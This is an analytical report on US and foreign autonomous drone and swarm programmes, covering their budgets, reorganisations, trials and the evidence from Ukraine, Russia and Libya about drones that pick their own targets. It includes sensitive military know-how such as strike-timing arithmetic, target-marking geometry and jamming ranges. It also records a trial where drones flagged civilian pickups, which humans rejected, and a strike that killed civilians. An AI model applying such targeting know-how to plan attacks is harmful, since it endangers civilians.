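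Press reports also described failed tests, including tests of target recognition software on uncrewed boats. Recognition is difficult from a boat because the camera sits low. From two metres above the water, the horizon is only about five kilometres away, and waves can hide much of a hull at far shorter distances. The boat's rolling also shifts the whole picture, much as a drone's turns do. If a detector was trained on pictures taken from aircraft or harbours, few of them would show such views. The reported failures are not enough to calculate a failure rate, which would also require the number of times the software ran and the images it processed.

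In 2025 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over the programme. Defense One calls DAWG "essentially a re-branding" of Replicator. In a March 2026 statement to the Senate, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Marks, 2026), DAWG's director, Major General Steven Marks, credits it with bringing operators and engineers together and shortening development times, and concludes that "this model works". The statement gives no test results and no number of drones delivered, so it only weakly supports that conclusion.

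The current programmes differ in how much they leave to the operator.

| Programme | What the machines have to do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Turn orders into tasks for drones, boats and vehicles of different makes | States the aim, limits, timing and priorities, and follows what the machines are doing |
| Swarm Forge | Search for, recognise and attack targets as a group | Intervenes as little as possible but keeps "meaningful human command" |
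| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Fly with a crewed fighter and carry out its pilot's orders | Flies the fighter and directs the drones |
| Drone Dominance | Fly to the target area and, in some models, steer the final approach | Picks the target |

### Orchestrator and the spoken order

Orchestrator is a competition for software that lets one person direct many unmanned vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, launched it on 13 January 2026 with DAWG and the Navy. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announces up to $100 million in awards. Companies had until 25 January to enter. The rounds get harder, and a company must pass each one to reach the next.

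The software has to accept orders by voice, text and touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led DAWG at the time, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in ordinary language instead of clicking through menus. For example, an officer might say, "Watch the harbour until midnight, stay two kilometres from the hospital, and follow any ship that leaves." The software would have to record the aim, the limit and the end time, identify which vehicles have suitable cameras and enough fuel, and divide the work among them. It would also have to change the plan when a ship leaves or a drone fails.

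It must also work with vehicles from any manufacturer. If ten makes of vehicle each used their own message format, direct communication between all of them would require 45 translators, one for each pair (10 × 9 / 2). A common format would reduce that to ten, one for each make. Without either solution, the operator needs a separate control station for each make.

Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. In the same statement, he said he wanted to act "at increased speed and tempo" to overwhelm adversaries. These aims are in tension because it takes time to understand what a group of drones is doing. Good software can reduce that time by showing the operator only what matters, but it then also determines what the operator doesn't see.

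The Pentagon said on 19 November 2026 that the programme was moving ahead. Evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and could connect different systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) adds that the evaluation focused on technologies that help operators understand the vehicles as well as direct them. A lower workload doesn't show that operators understand the drones, since an operator who stops checking them also has less to do. The Pentagon plans to publish results only after the competition ends, so it is too early to tell whether the winning software reduces workload or improves understanding.

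OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a limited part in the competition. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that it partnered with two defence companies the Pentagon had selected. Two anonymous people familiar with the matter said its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to the weapons or have authority over targeting. Their description does not cover what the partners' own software does.

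Translation can still affect what a swarm attacks. If a commander orders drones to strike armoured vehicles "around the bridge", the system has to turn "around" into a distance. A radius of 400 metres covers four times the area of a 200-metre one. If cars and farm machines are spread evenly, it will also contain four times as many objects that the drones' detector could mistake for armour. Speech recognition software that transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" can cause similar problems. The system could reduce these risks by drawing the area on a map and waiting for the commander to confirm it, though this would add a few seconds.

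### What a Swarm Forge team has to build

Orchestrator concerns the connection between a person and a fleet. Swarm Forge, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office runs, is about what a group of small drones can do once it has an order. The office invited proposals in spring 2026 with an unusually frank admission that the United States lacks both the drones and the doctrine to use them in coordinated masses. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* quotes the main requirements:

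- At least four drones must operate at the same time.
- The swarm must combine drones and control software from more than one company.
- Control must be decentralised, so that the loss of one drone does not stop the rest.
- The drones need automatic target recognition for several classes of object.
- They must navigate without GPS and keep communicating under jamming.
- The group should complete whole missions by itself, either reconnaissance or "Find, Fix, Finish", in which "finish" means attacking the target.

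Four drones from different companies that coordinate well could be a bigger technical achievement than a large group of identical aircraft. Drones from different companies may measure position differently, send updates at different rates, or disagree about whether an area is already taken. The swarms of 96 or 200 drones in Chinese broadcasts appear to consist mostly of drones from one maker, and CETC lists mixed swarms that hold up under jamming among the things China still has to work on. A group of four does make assignment easier, because there are only 24 ways to assign four drones to four areas and a very simple program can compare them all.

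The office also wants drones whose confidence thresholds and target classes can change during a mission. An operator whose drones have found nothing for an hour will be tempted to lower the threshold and accept many more false reports. Changing the classes can matter even more, because adding pickup trucks when the enemy starts using them makes every farmer's pickup in the area a possible target.

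It is not entirely clear whether a person or the software would make these changes. The solicitation mentions "dynamic operator control", which suggests a person, but also calls the adjustments "in-field learning", which suggests the software could. If the software adjusts its own threshold, a test before the mission is a weaker guide to how the drones will behave during it. Another item on the list, "adaptive and emergent behaviors", raises the same problem. Emergent behaviour, such as the turning of Reynolds's flock, can make a swarm flexible, but nobody programs it directly, and it is harder for an operator to predict.

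The wording on the human role is similarly unclear. Under the heading of human-in-the-loop requirements, officials ask for "minimal operator intervention required for swarm control" and for systems that remain under "meaningful human command". This could equally describe an operator who leaves the flying to the drones but approves every strike, or one who gives an order at the start and then watches. The heading supports the first reading, but the phrase "end-to-end autonomous completion", used for a mission that ends in an attack, supports the second. Under the second reading, the swarm would be an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition.

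The word "command" also differs from "control", the word campaigners and diplomats use. A general commands a division without controlling each shot. Officials may have chosen "command" for that reason, or because it is the normal military term. American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so companies could design systems that need this approval or systems that don't.

The Pentagon plans to hold a trial, known as a Crucible, every quarter, and aims to have tested swarms ready to hand to military units within 90 days. Each swarm would come with its software, controls and tactics. Ninety days is enough time to correct faults found in a trial, but not to test the drones in a different season, and a change of season can reduce a detector's accuracy.

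### Four drones and some inflatable tanks

The best-known American test took place on 8 January 2026, before the solicitation. A small group of troops at Camp Blanding in Florida launched four first-person-view drones towards a column of inflatable tanks. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes a video in which one drone led and guided the other three to their targets, which exploded at almost the same time. A defence official said that a single operator commanded three different types of drone over a shared communication system. He called this the first "kinetic" drone swarm on American soil, meaning the first to carry live explosives.

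The demonstration provides little evidence about target recognition. When DefenseScoop asked the official whether or how the swarm used AI, he did not specify. The operator may have marked each tank on a screen beforehand, in which case the drones needed only terminal guidance or a set of coordinates. The inflatable tanks also made it a poor test of recognition, because armies use them as decoys and software that identified them as tanks would have misidentified them.

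Making several drones explode at nearly the same time requires only simple calculations. Suppose three drones fly at 20 metres a second and their targets are 900, 1,000 and 1,200 metres away. The flights take 45, 50 and 60 seconds, so the drones reach their targets at the same time if the first waits 15 seconds and the second 10. This requires a shared clock and known distances, but no information about what the targets are. Simultaneous strikes are useful in combat because they give vehicles less time to scatter after a first explosion and force defenders to deal with all the drones at once.

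Auterion supplied technology for the demonstration and has also held one in Maryland. *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports the company's claim that one operator guided three armed drones against three separate targets at the same time. That fits DefenseScoop's account of a leader and three followers. But Auterion dates the event to 13 January, while the Pentagon dates its footage to 8 January. Either one date is wrong or there were two very similar events within a week.

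Auterion also calls the strike a global first for one person using several small armed drones. The Pentagon claims only a first on American soil, and DefenseScoop mentions that Israel reportedly used a drone swarm against Hamas in Gaza in 2021. Whether Auterion's claim is true depends on what the Israeli drones did and how many people controlled them.

Nathan Ecelbarger, whose US National Drone Association helped run the event, told DefenseScoop that restrictions and red tape had prevented this kind of testing at many American bases, which helps explain why such a modest test counted as a milestone. He expects commanders eventually to face swarms of hundreds or more, and says that the right ratio of people to drones "won't be solved on paper or powerpoint". That is a reason to run more live tests, though tests with inflatable tanks can resolve only part of the question.

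### The June and September rounds

A larger trial took place at Camp Blanding from 22 to 26 June. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026), published three weeks beforehand, reported that the Chief Digital and AI Office had chosen 25 companies from 133 submissions. They included large arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, newer firms such as Anduril, Shield AI and the German company Helsing, and Auterion again. Some of the 25 were there only to observe, but all were to receive contracts to continue the work.

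Lockheed Martin says its swarm software successfully delivered both offensive and defensive capabilities at the June event. To judge the company's claim about its own product, one would need to know how many missions the drones attempted, how many real targets and harmless objects were on the range, and how often a person had to step in. Even 20 missions without a mistake would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent.

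Another round was due in September under the quarterly schedule. Repeated rounds could eventually provide better evidence than single demonstrations if the office kept the tasks similar enough to compare. The office would also need to publish the failures, because companies hoping for contracts have little reason to publish their own.

### LUCAS and old decisions

Small first-person-view drones rarely fly more than a few tens of kilometres. For longer distances, the Pentagon has LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone modelled on the Iranian Shahed. According to a Senate Armed Services Committee transcript (2026), Drone Dominance covers small first-person-view drones, while DAWG leads on larger one-way attack drones.

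Like the Shahed, LUCAS can hit a building by following a programmed route. The Pentagon wants to add autonomy software and planned to demonstrate it in autumn 2026. Software that coordinates several LUCAS drones could make them arrive together from different directions or change their routes after losses, but the target would still be the building that planners had chosen.

Software that finds targets would be a much bigger change. At roughly 185 kilometres an hour, a Shahed takes about 2.7 hours to fly 500 kilometres, long enough for a truck at 60 kilometres an hour to drive 160 kilometres. To hit the truck, the drone would have to search an area and recognise it on its own, or send pictures to a person over a satellite link. If the link fails, the last human decision is almost three hours old, compared with seconds for a small drone that loses its link just before impact.

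### A wingman for each side of the fighter

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, much like China's GJ-11. General Atomics' prototype first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October. The Air Force buys the aircraft and the software that flies its missions from different companies, so that it can replace one without replacing the other. Swarm Forge also mixes vendors, but its machines are much cheaper.

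Early Air Force planning assumed two of these drones per fighter. The number is low partly because of their cost and partly because the pilot directing them is also flying a fighter, possibly under fire. The drones must therefore hold formation, avoid collisions and carry out orders, such as scanning an area, with little attention from the pilot. Air Force leaders have said, however, that a person will decide whether to fire a missile.

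Congress has been less generous to this programme than to cheaper drones. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence policy bill that would cut the programme's research funding by nearly $137 million, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Both chambers would still have to agree on the bill.

### More drones are not more autonomy

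The Pentagon's most visible drone programme, Drone Dominance, is primarily about quantity. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department wants to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027. In the programme's second competition, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone. All 11 types in the long-distance part reached 15 kilometres. This result measures range and reliability, but not whether the drones can recognise targets or work together.

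Some of the drones steer themselves. Neros, which won an order for 14,000 drones, says its winning model can "fly itself to an operator-selected target" (Military Times, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, 2026). This is terminal guidance, so a person still has to choose each drone's target.

### The $54.6 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG for the next fiscal year, about 240 times the current year's $225.9 million. This may be the largest single-year rise of any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

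The comparison exaggerates how much more the Pentagon wants to spend on autonomy. An official told Task &amp; Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts" for the first time, including buying, training and maintenance. Some of these costs would previously have been in other parts of the budget. The official gave the total as $53.6 billion, and ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down the same amount:

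| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying troops under threat of attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

ExecutiveGov attributes this money to Drone Dominance, and Task & Purpose to DAWG. Only 8 percent of it, $4.5 billion, is specifically for making machines work together. That is less than a third of the amount for defence against drones, but about 20 times DAWG's entire budget the year before.

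Nearly all of the money depends on budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority. The administration put $53.6 billion for drones into a $350 billion reconciliation request. The remaining $1 billion or so of DAWG's request was probably in the regular budget, because the House Appropriations Committee gave DAWG that amount in its own bill. The committee passed the bill by 34 votes to 27 and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

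Senior Senate Republicans also resisted. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the subcommittee on defence spending, said in June that another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). The House later passed a budget resolution with only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts. The Senate had not acted by 14 October, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*.

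In November, Senate appropriators proposed another route, a bill that would give DAWG an additional $3 billion through the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about 5 percent of what the Pentagon asked for, but more than 13 times DAWG's previous budget. The House's $1 billion would more than quadruple that budget. Neither bill was law at that point.

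Much of the disagreement is about how to pay for drones rather than whether to have them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes the roughly $50 billion as a one-time investment that would take the armed forces from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* counters that progress depends on steady yearly increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it. On cheap attack drones, the committee has the better argument. A single large payment can build factories, but the military must keep buying the drones because they explode when used, and their software needs new training pictures whenever the enemy changes its camouflage or jamming.

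If the reconciliation money never comes, the Pentagon may move money from other programs. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect spending on low-cost autonomous ones. That would be a bigger commitment than asking for extra money, because every conventional weapon has supporters in Congress.

### One manager, then one command

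Replicator's successor, DAWG, came under new management before Congress decided on its budget. On 29 June 2026, Hegseth signed a memo creating a single manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the Deputy Secretary. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), this official oversees DAWG and its funding, and directs work on small and medium drones, uncrewed boats and swarming software. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) DAWG's staff stay where they are. The manager has authority over only the three lightest of the Pentagon's five drone classes, which excludes aircraft as large as the fighter wingmen.

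The change could solve a problem that Orchestrator and Swarm Forge both face, because the new manager can require companies to use common technical standards. It also gives one official a lot of power. The manager oversees buying, sets safety certification standards, supervises operational testing, decides when a system is ready for mass production and can, within the limits of the law, stop a system from reaching the troops. One person with the authority to stop a bad drone may be better than several offices that each leave the decision to another. But the memo tells other departments that "speed of execution is paramount", and an official who must deliver drones quickly has a reason to accept a borderline test result.

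The memo does not give the manager authority over how the armed forces use the drones. A different official remains responsible for autonomy policy and must coordinate it with the manager. In July the Pentagon declined to say whether anyone was filling the post even temporarily, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*.

Hegseth has since proposed a further reorganisation, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general or admiral. Normally the Army, Navy and other services buy weapons, and combatant commands lead the forces that use them. The new command would have its own powers to buy autonomous systems as well as deploy them. Its target date is 1 October 2027. Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reported in June that senators had proposed a similar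 command before Hegseth announced his, but a committee staffer described its acquisition powers as limited. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in early September that Congress had not yet passed the year's defence policy act.

Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up money is supposed to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill. Planning is going ahead anyway. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that two months after Hegseth's proposal, the leaders of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort headed by Owen West, sent a memo with near-term deadlines for setting up the command. If the command opens on time, responsibility for this work will have passed from Replicator to DAWG, then to the portfolio manager and then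 to the new command in just over four years. That makes it harder to find out why Replicator missed its deadline and whether anyone has fixed the recognition software that failed on the boats.

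## How well do these drones work outside a demonstration?

The Atlas broadcast and the Camp Blanding video each show drones succeeding once, in a test arranged by people who wanted them to succeed, and neither includes a count of failures. Better evidence has to come from trials scored by someone other than the maker, and from the war in Ukraine, where the enemy tries to make the drones fail.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

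The table runs roughly from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | Someone has worked out a method | Whether anyone has built it |
| Simulation | The method works, or fails, under the programmed conditions | How it copes with real cameras, wind and jamming |
| Staged flight | The hardware can do the task at least once | How often it fails, and in what conditions |
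| Independent trial | How often it succeeds under known conditions | What happens when an enemy adapts |
| Combat | It can work against an enemy | How often it works, unless someone counts every launch |

Combat comes last because fighting an enemy is the hardest test, but a scored trial is better for measuring a success rate. Its organiser knows how many drones took off and what they were supposed to hit. In a war, units often lose drones without finding out why, and armies prefer to publish their hits rather than their misses.

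Patents can show who is working on a problem. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian outlet AIN, 2026), a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, traced a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology who spoke in 2022 about drone cameras and navigation without GPS. His name later appeared on patents for recognising military vehicles and guiding aircraft. The patents do not prove that any Russian weapon uses his methods, and investigators would need wreckage to establish that.

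Borne and colleagues found that tracking got worse when they simulated a small onboard computer. This is a useful warning about cheap drones, because failures in simulation are stronger evidence than successes.

### Five drones and a tank from 1984

Auterion, which supplied technology for the Florida strike on inflatable tanks, also demonstrates its drones on a farm in Maryland. Katrina Manson described a flight there for Bloomberg in August 2026, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) is a long Ukrainian translation of her story. Five small quadcopters rose from a field of young maize and formed a V. A working British tank, which the company's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, had bought online for a little over $100,000, stood at the other end of the field.

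The operator zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone, marked five patches of the tank and pressed one button. The drones then flew about 200 metres without further control and hit the side of the tank one after another. They carried chalk instead of explosives, and one of them caught fire.

The demonstration combined formation flying with terminal guidance, but a person recognised the target. Marking five separate points on one tank is still difficult because the tank looks small on camera. With a 60-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a seven-metre tank at 200 metres is about 58 pixels long, which leaves fewer than 12 pixels for each of five patches side by side. The operator marked the patches in the lead drone's image. The other four drones view the tank from slightly different angles, so each presumably has to locate its own patch again.

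The distance of 200 metres was realistic, since Russia's portable jammers reach 200 to 300 metres. At 20 metres a second, the drones would cover it in ten seconds. But nobody was shooting at the drones, and the tank had no crew trying to hide it.

RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, gives the same distance and combat figures, but it is summarising the same Bloomberg story, so it does not confirm them.

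Auterion has flown larger groups. According to InternetUA, the company has controlled two swarms of 11 drones at once. Biggs, in Resilience Media, quotes Auterion as saying it showed "swarms of 22 systems" with the US Marine Corps. If both statements refer to the same flights, the 22 drones were two groups of 11, which are easier to coordinate than one group of 22.

### A Swedish drone that chose its target

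In a test in Sweden in January 2026, a drone both chose its target and flew to it. The drone was a prototype of ALMA, a cheap loitering munition from the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, with recognition software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout. The test became widely known only in September.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a person started the mission by pressing a button. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, found several possible targets and worked out their positions. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds, and a pilot could have taken over at any time. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by people and that its radio link stayed up throughout.

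People had set the mission to engage an armoured engineering vehicle, so the software only had to recognise that vehicle to rank it first, not judge which target mattered most. The software still picked the individual vehicle, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, with the standby pilot as a human on the loop.

Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says that the drone did not rely on continuous radio links to adjust its flight path. A test with a working link cannot fully confirm this. In a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, the company completely cut the link to a computer that was in a laboratory in Uppsala rather than on a drone. The computer kept recognising objects at full speed and sent its stored results when the connection returned.

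One successful attack also gives little idea of the failure rate, because even a drone that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single test. By September, no combat use or official NATO order had followed.

### Trials that someone else scored

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme held its first competition at Fort Benning in February 2026. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) reports that Skycutter, a small British company with experience at the Ukrainian front, won with 99.3 points, and Neros, from California, came second with 87.5. These public scores are much better evidence than a company's video, but the competition tested attack drones in general, so a high score could come from a good pilot and a reliable radio rather than from good software.

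The June round of Swarm Forge tested whether drones could tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic scenario. According to InternetUA, an anonymous defence official said that some drones flagged white Chevrolet pickups for attack, although these were civilian vehicles parked outside the designated area of operations. Human commanders rejected the targets.

The official thought the software had fallen back on an older pattern, because developers had trained it to find white Toyota Hilux pickups in the desert. That is plausible, since Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. His company sells a way to keep retraining models in the field, so he has an interest in saying this, but the white pickups are a good example of the problem.

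The drones proposed vehicles outside the area either because they had misjudged where the pickups were or because the software did not apply the boundary before proposing targets. The second fault would be much easier to fix. Training does not explain the error, because checking whether a position lies inside a boundary takes a simple calculation and no recognition.

The official did not name the companies or give the number of correct proposals, so nobody outside the programme can calculate the drones' precision. He also said that the Pentagon had found no company able to do everything Swarm Forge requires, and that it planned to combine several. Fitting enough computing power on attack drones was still difficult. Someone at another participating company said that setting up the radios was still difficult too.

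These admissions are more credible than the successes companies have announced from the same programme. But the Pentagon designs the trials, buys the drones and has to defend the spending to Congress, so it is not a fully independent judge.

Ukraine has a stronger reason to test drones strictly, since its soldiers depend on them. Fortune (2025) reports that many American drones failed there because jamming made them veer off course or crash. The American company Shield AI spent eight months in 2024 adapting its V-BAT reconnaissance drone, which then passed demanding Ukrainian jamming tests. The company says that in 2025 the drone flew more than 35 missions and identified more than 200 Russian targets. That is about six per mission, but the drone's accuracy can't be calculated without the number of wrong identifications.

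### Six thousand strikes, and how many misses?

Meier told Bloomberg that drones with Auterion's technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that newer versions had made hundreds of strikes using automatic target recognition. Both figures come from the company, and a representative of Ukraine's armed forces said he could not comment on them.

Meier said that a human commander always checks the target before a strike, and InternetUA notes that Auterion's drones in Ukraine operate one at a time. In most of the 6,000 strikes, therefore, the drone's autonomy was probably limited to guiding itself on the final approach to a target that a person had chosen.

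According to Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program*, Auterion had shipped more than 30,000 of its guidance kits to Ukraine by January 2026. That makes at most one reported strike for every five kits. This ratio is not a hit rate, because some kits were probably still in storage, and others may have been on drones that crashed on the way or that a pilot flew by hand to the end.

No independent hit rates with and without terminal guidance are available to show how much the technology helps. The closest figures come from interviews in the CSIS study of Ukraine. According to the study's summary, autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. The hit rates that interviewees gave for manual and guided strikes imply an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times, so the summary's estimate is at the low end of that range.

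Russia makes a similar claim about the Lancet, a loitering munition. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, from the US Army War College, repeats Moscow's figure of a 77.7 percent hit rate by mid-2024 against targets such as mobile artillery and air-defence launchers. That figure comes from an army describing its own weapon, and there is no comparable rate for Lancets without guidance. Lancets also get help finding targets. Before one destroyed a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun in January 2026, reconnaissance drones had sent the gun's coordinates.

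A hit rate also depends on which flights one counts. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, and jamming, nets and crashes stop 50 of them before they can lock on. If 40 of the remaining 50 hit, the hit rate is 80 percent among the drones that had a chance to lock on, but 40 percent among all those launched. A company can truthfully advertise the 80 percent. To measure what the guidance adds, an army would have to switch it on for a random half of its drones, send both halves against similar targets and count every launch.

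There is better evidence that terminal guidance can work. According to McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms*, a Ukrainian first-person-view drone hit a Russian tank in November 2025 after losing its link, though a person had chosen the target. She writes that reliable numbers are unavailable, but that drones with AI features seem to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have used.

Drones have also begun to coordinate with each other in combat. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes small groups of Ukrainian drones that use software from the American start-up Swarmer. A person sets the target, and the drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. One unit had used the software more than 100 times. The article calls such swarms a "battlefield staple", which seems too strong for groups this small in a war that consumes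 hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) says that people overuse the word "swarm" and routinely apply it to large Shahed attacks.

### Drones without a radio

The strongest evidence for drones that choose their own targets in combat comes from wrecks of the V2U, which Russia began using in early 2025. McAuliffe reports that Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer with AI software in recovered drones. McAuliffe also reports that versions from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication, which means no operator could have steered them or called them back.

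A Shahed on a programmed route doesn't need a radio, so a missing radio does not prove that a drone selects its own targets. The recognition software makes the case much stronger, but a person could have loaded a picture of one particular building or bridge before launch, leaving the drone only to find it. To rule this out, analysts would need to know what the software was set to recognize.

In another case, investigators found an unencrypted Nvidia module in the wreckage and could still read the object-recognition code, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). This seems to be the July 2026 strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia that, according to McAuliffe, killed three civilians. She calls the drone partially autonomous because people picked the general area and the software picked the final point to hit.

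Readable code is unusually good evidence, because investigators may be able to run the software on test pictures and measure how often it mistakes a petrol station or a bus for a military target. But the code can't show whether the software made a mistake in this case, since the drone may have hit the kind of object its operators had told it to look for.

Ukraine seems to be moving in the same direction. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of its Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them. Developers trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. It is unclear from Brown's description whether a person still confirms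 each target over a link. If nobody does, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon on a much larger scale than the Swedish prototype.

McAuliffe mentions two further Ukrainian cases. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said a drone that could select targets without contact with a pilot had taken part in strikes in Crimea, though Ukraine was not mass-producing it. Reports also described autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, but their targets may have been programmed in advance.

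Russia and Ukraine are both still in the early stages of combat testing software that selects a target and decides to attack, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, says in tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*. Russian soldiers have published videos in which coloured boxes surround vehicles and buildings. Nobody has independently verified the videos, and the boxes would show only that a detector was running, not that it chose the target.

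In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (December 2026), Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says that Russia is using AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, but that automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors. The CSIS study is more optimistic, reporting that recognition ranges in combat have grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre and that the software counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Lee's view fits the published tests better, since even a detector tested on close-up photographs lost about a third of its score when the vehicles were camouflaged.

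### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The argument over whether a drone has attacked people by itself predates the V2U. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that in 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with drones and loitering munitions. These weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator.

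The panel did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or state that one had killed anybody, though many news reports presented its account as the first killing by an autonomous drone. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator has to approve an attack. The panel and STM could both be right, because a drone can have an autonomous mode that its users leave switched off. Without logs or recovered software, the case remains undecided. The investigators of the petrol station strike have much more evidence.

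### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

In 2026, CSIS judged that nobody had fielded a drone with true end-to-end onboard autonomy, and that Russia's V2U came closest. The cases above allow a rough check of that judgment.

| Drone | What people chose | What the software chose | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auterion, Maryland | The tank and five points on it | The final flight path | A reporter's account |
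| ALMA, Sweden | The area and the type of vehicle | The individual vehicle | A demonstration by the makers |
| Hornet, Ukraine | A rough area | Apparently the target | An outside expert's description |
| Russian drone, Zaporizhzhia | A general area | The point to hit | Wreckage with readable code |
| V2U, Russia | Unclear | Apparently the target | Wreckage without a radio |
| Kargu-2, Libya | Disputed | Disputed | A UN panel's report |

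CSIS considers a drone fully autonomous only if, given just a goal, it can plan its route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. None of the six clearly does all of this. The Swedish drone comes close, but it was a prototype in a prepared test. In at least three of the other cases, people had narrowed the problem by choosing an area or a target beforehand.

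The judgement therefore holds under CSIS's own definition, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a weapon can hit the wrong people without planning its own route. The V2U has probably met the ICRC's less demanding definition in combat since 2025, which may be why the same brief also calls Russia's systems "fully autonomous".

### China and the United States compared

Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, Russia and Sweden, so it bears on China and the United States only indirectly.

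| | China | United States | Can one compare them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat experience | No war since the late 1970s | Recent wars, and American software in use in Ukraine | Yes, the United States has more |
| Production | Factories able to make a million or more cheap drones a year | Tens of thousands a year | Roughly, and China is far ahead |
| Recognition | One correct choice among three vehicles on television | Some drones in a trial proposed civilian pickups | No |
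| Coordination | Claims of 96 and 200 drones under one person | Three armed drones in Florida, and 22 drones by Auterion's account | No |
| Openness | State television, patents, tenders and a few admissions | Budgets, public scores and officials who describe failures | Yes, the United States is more open |

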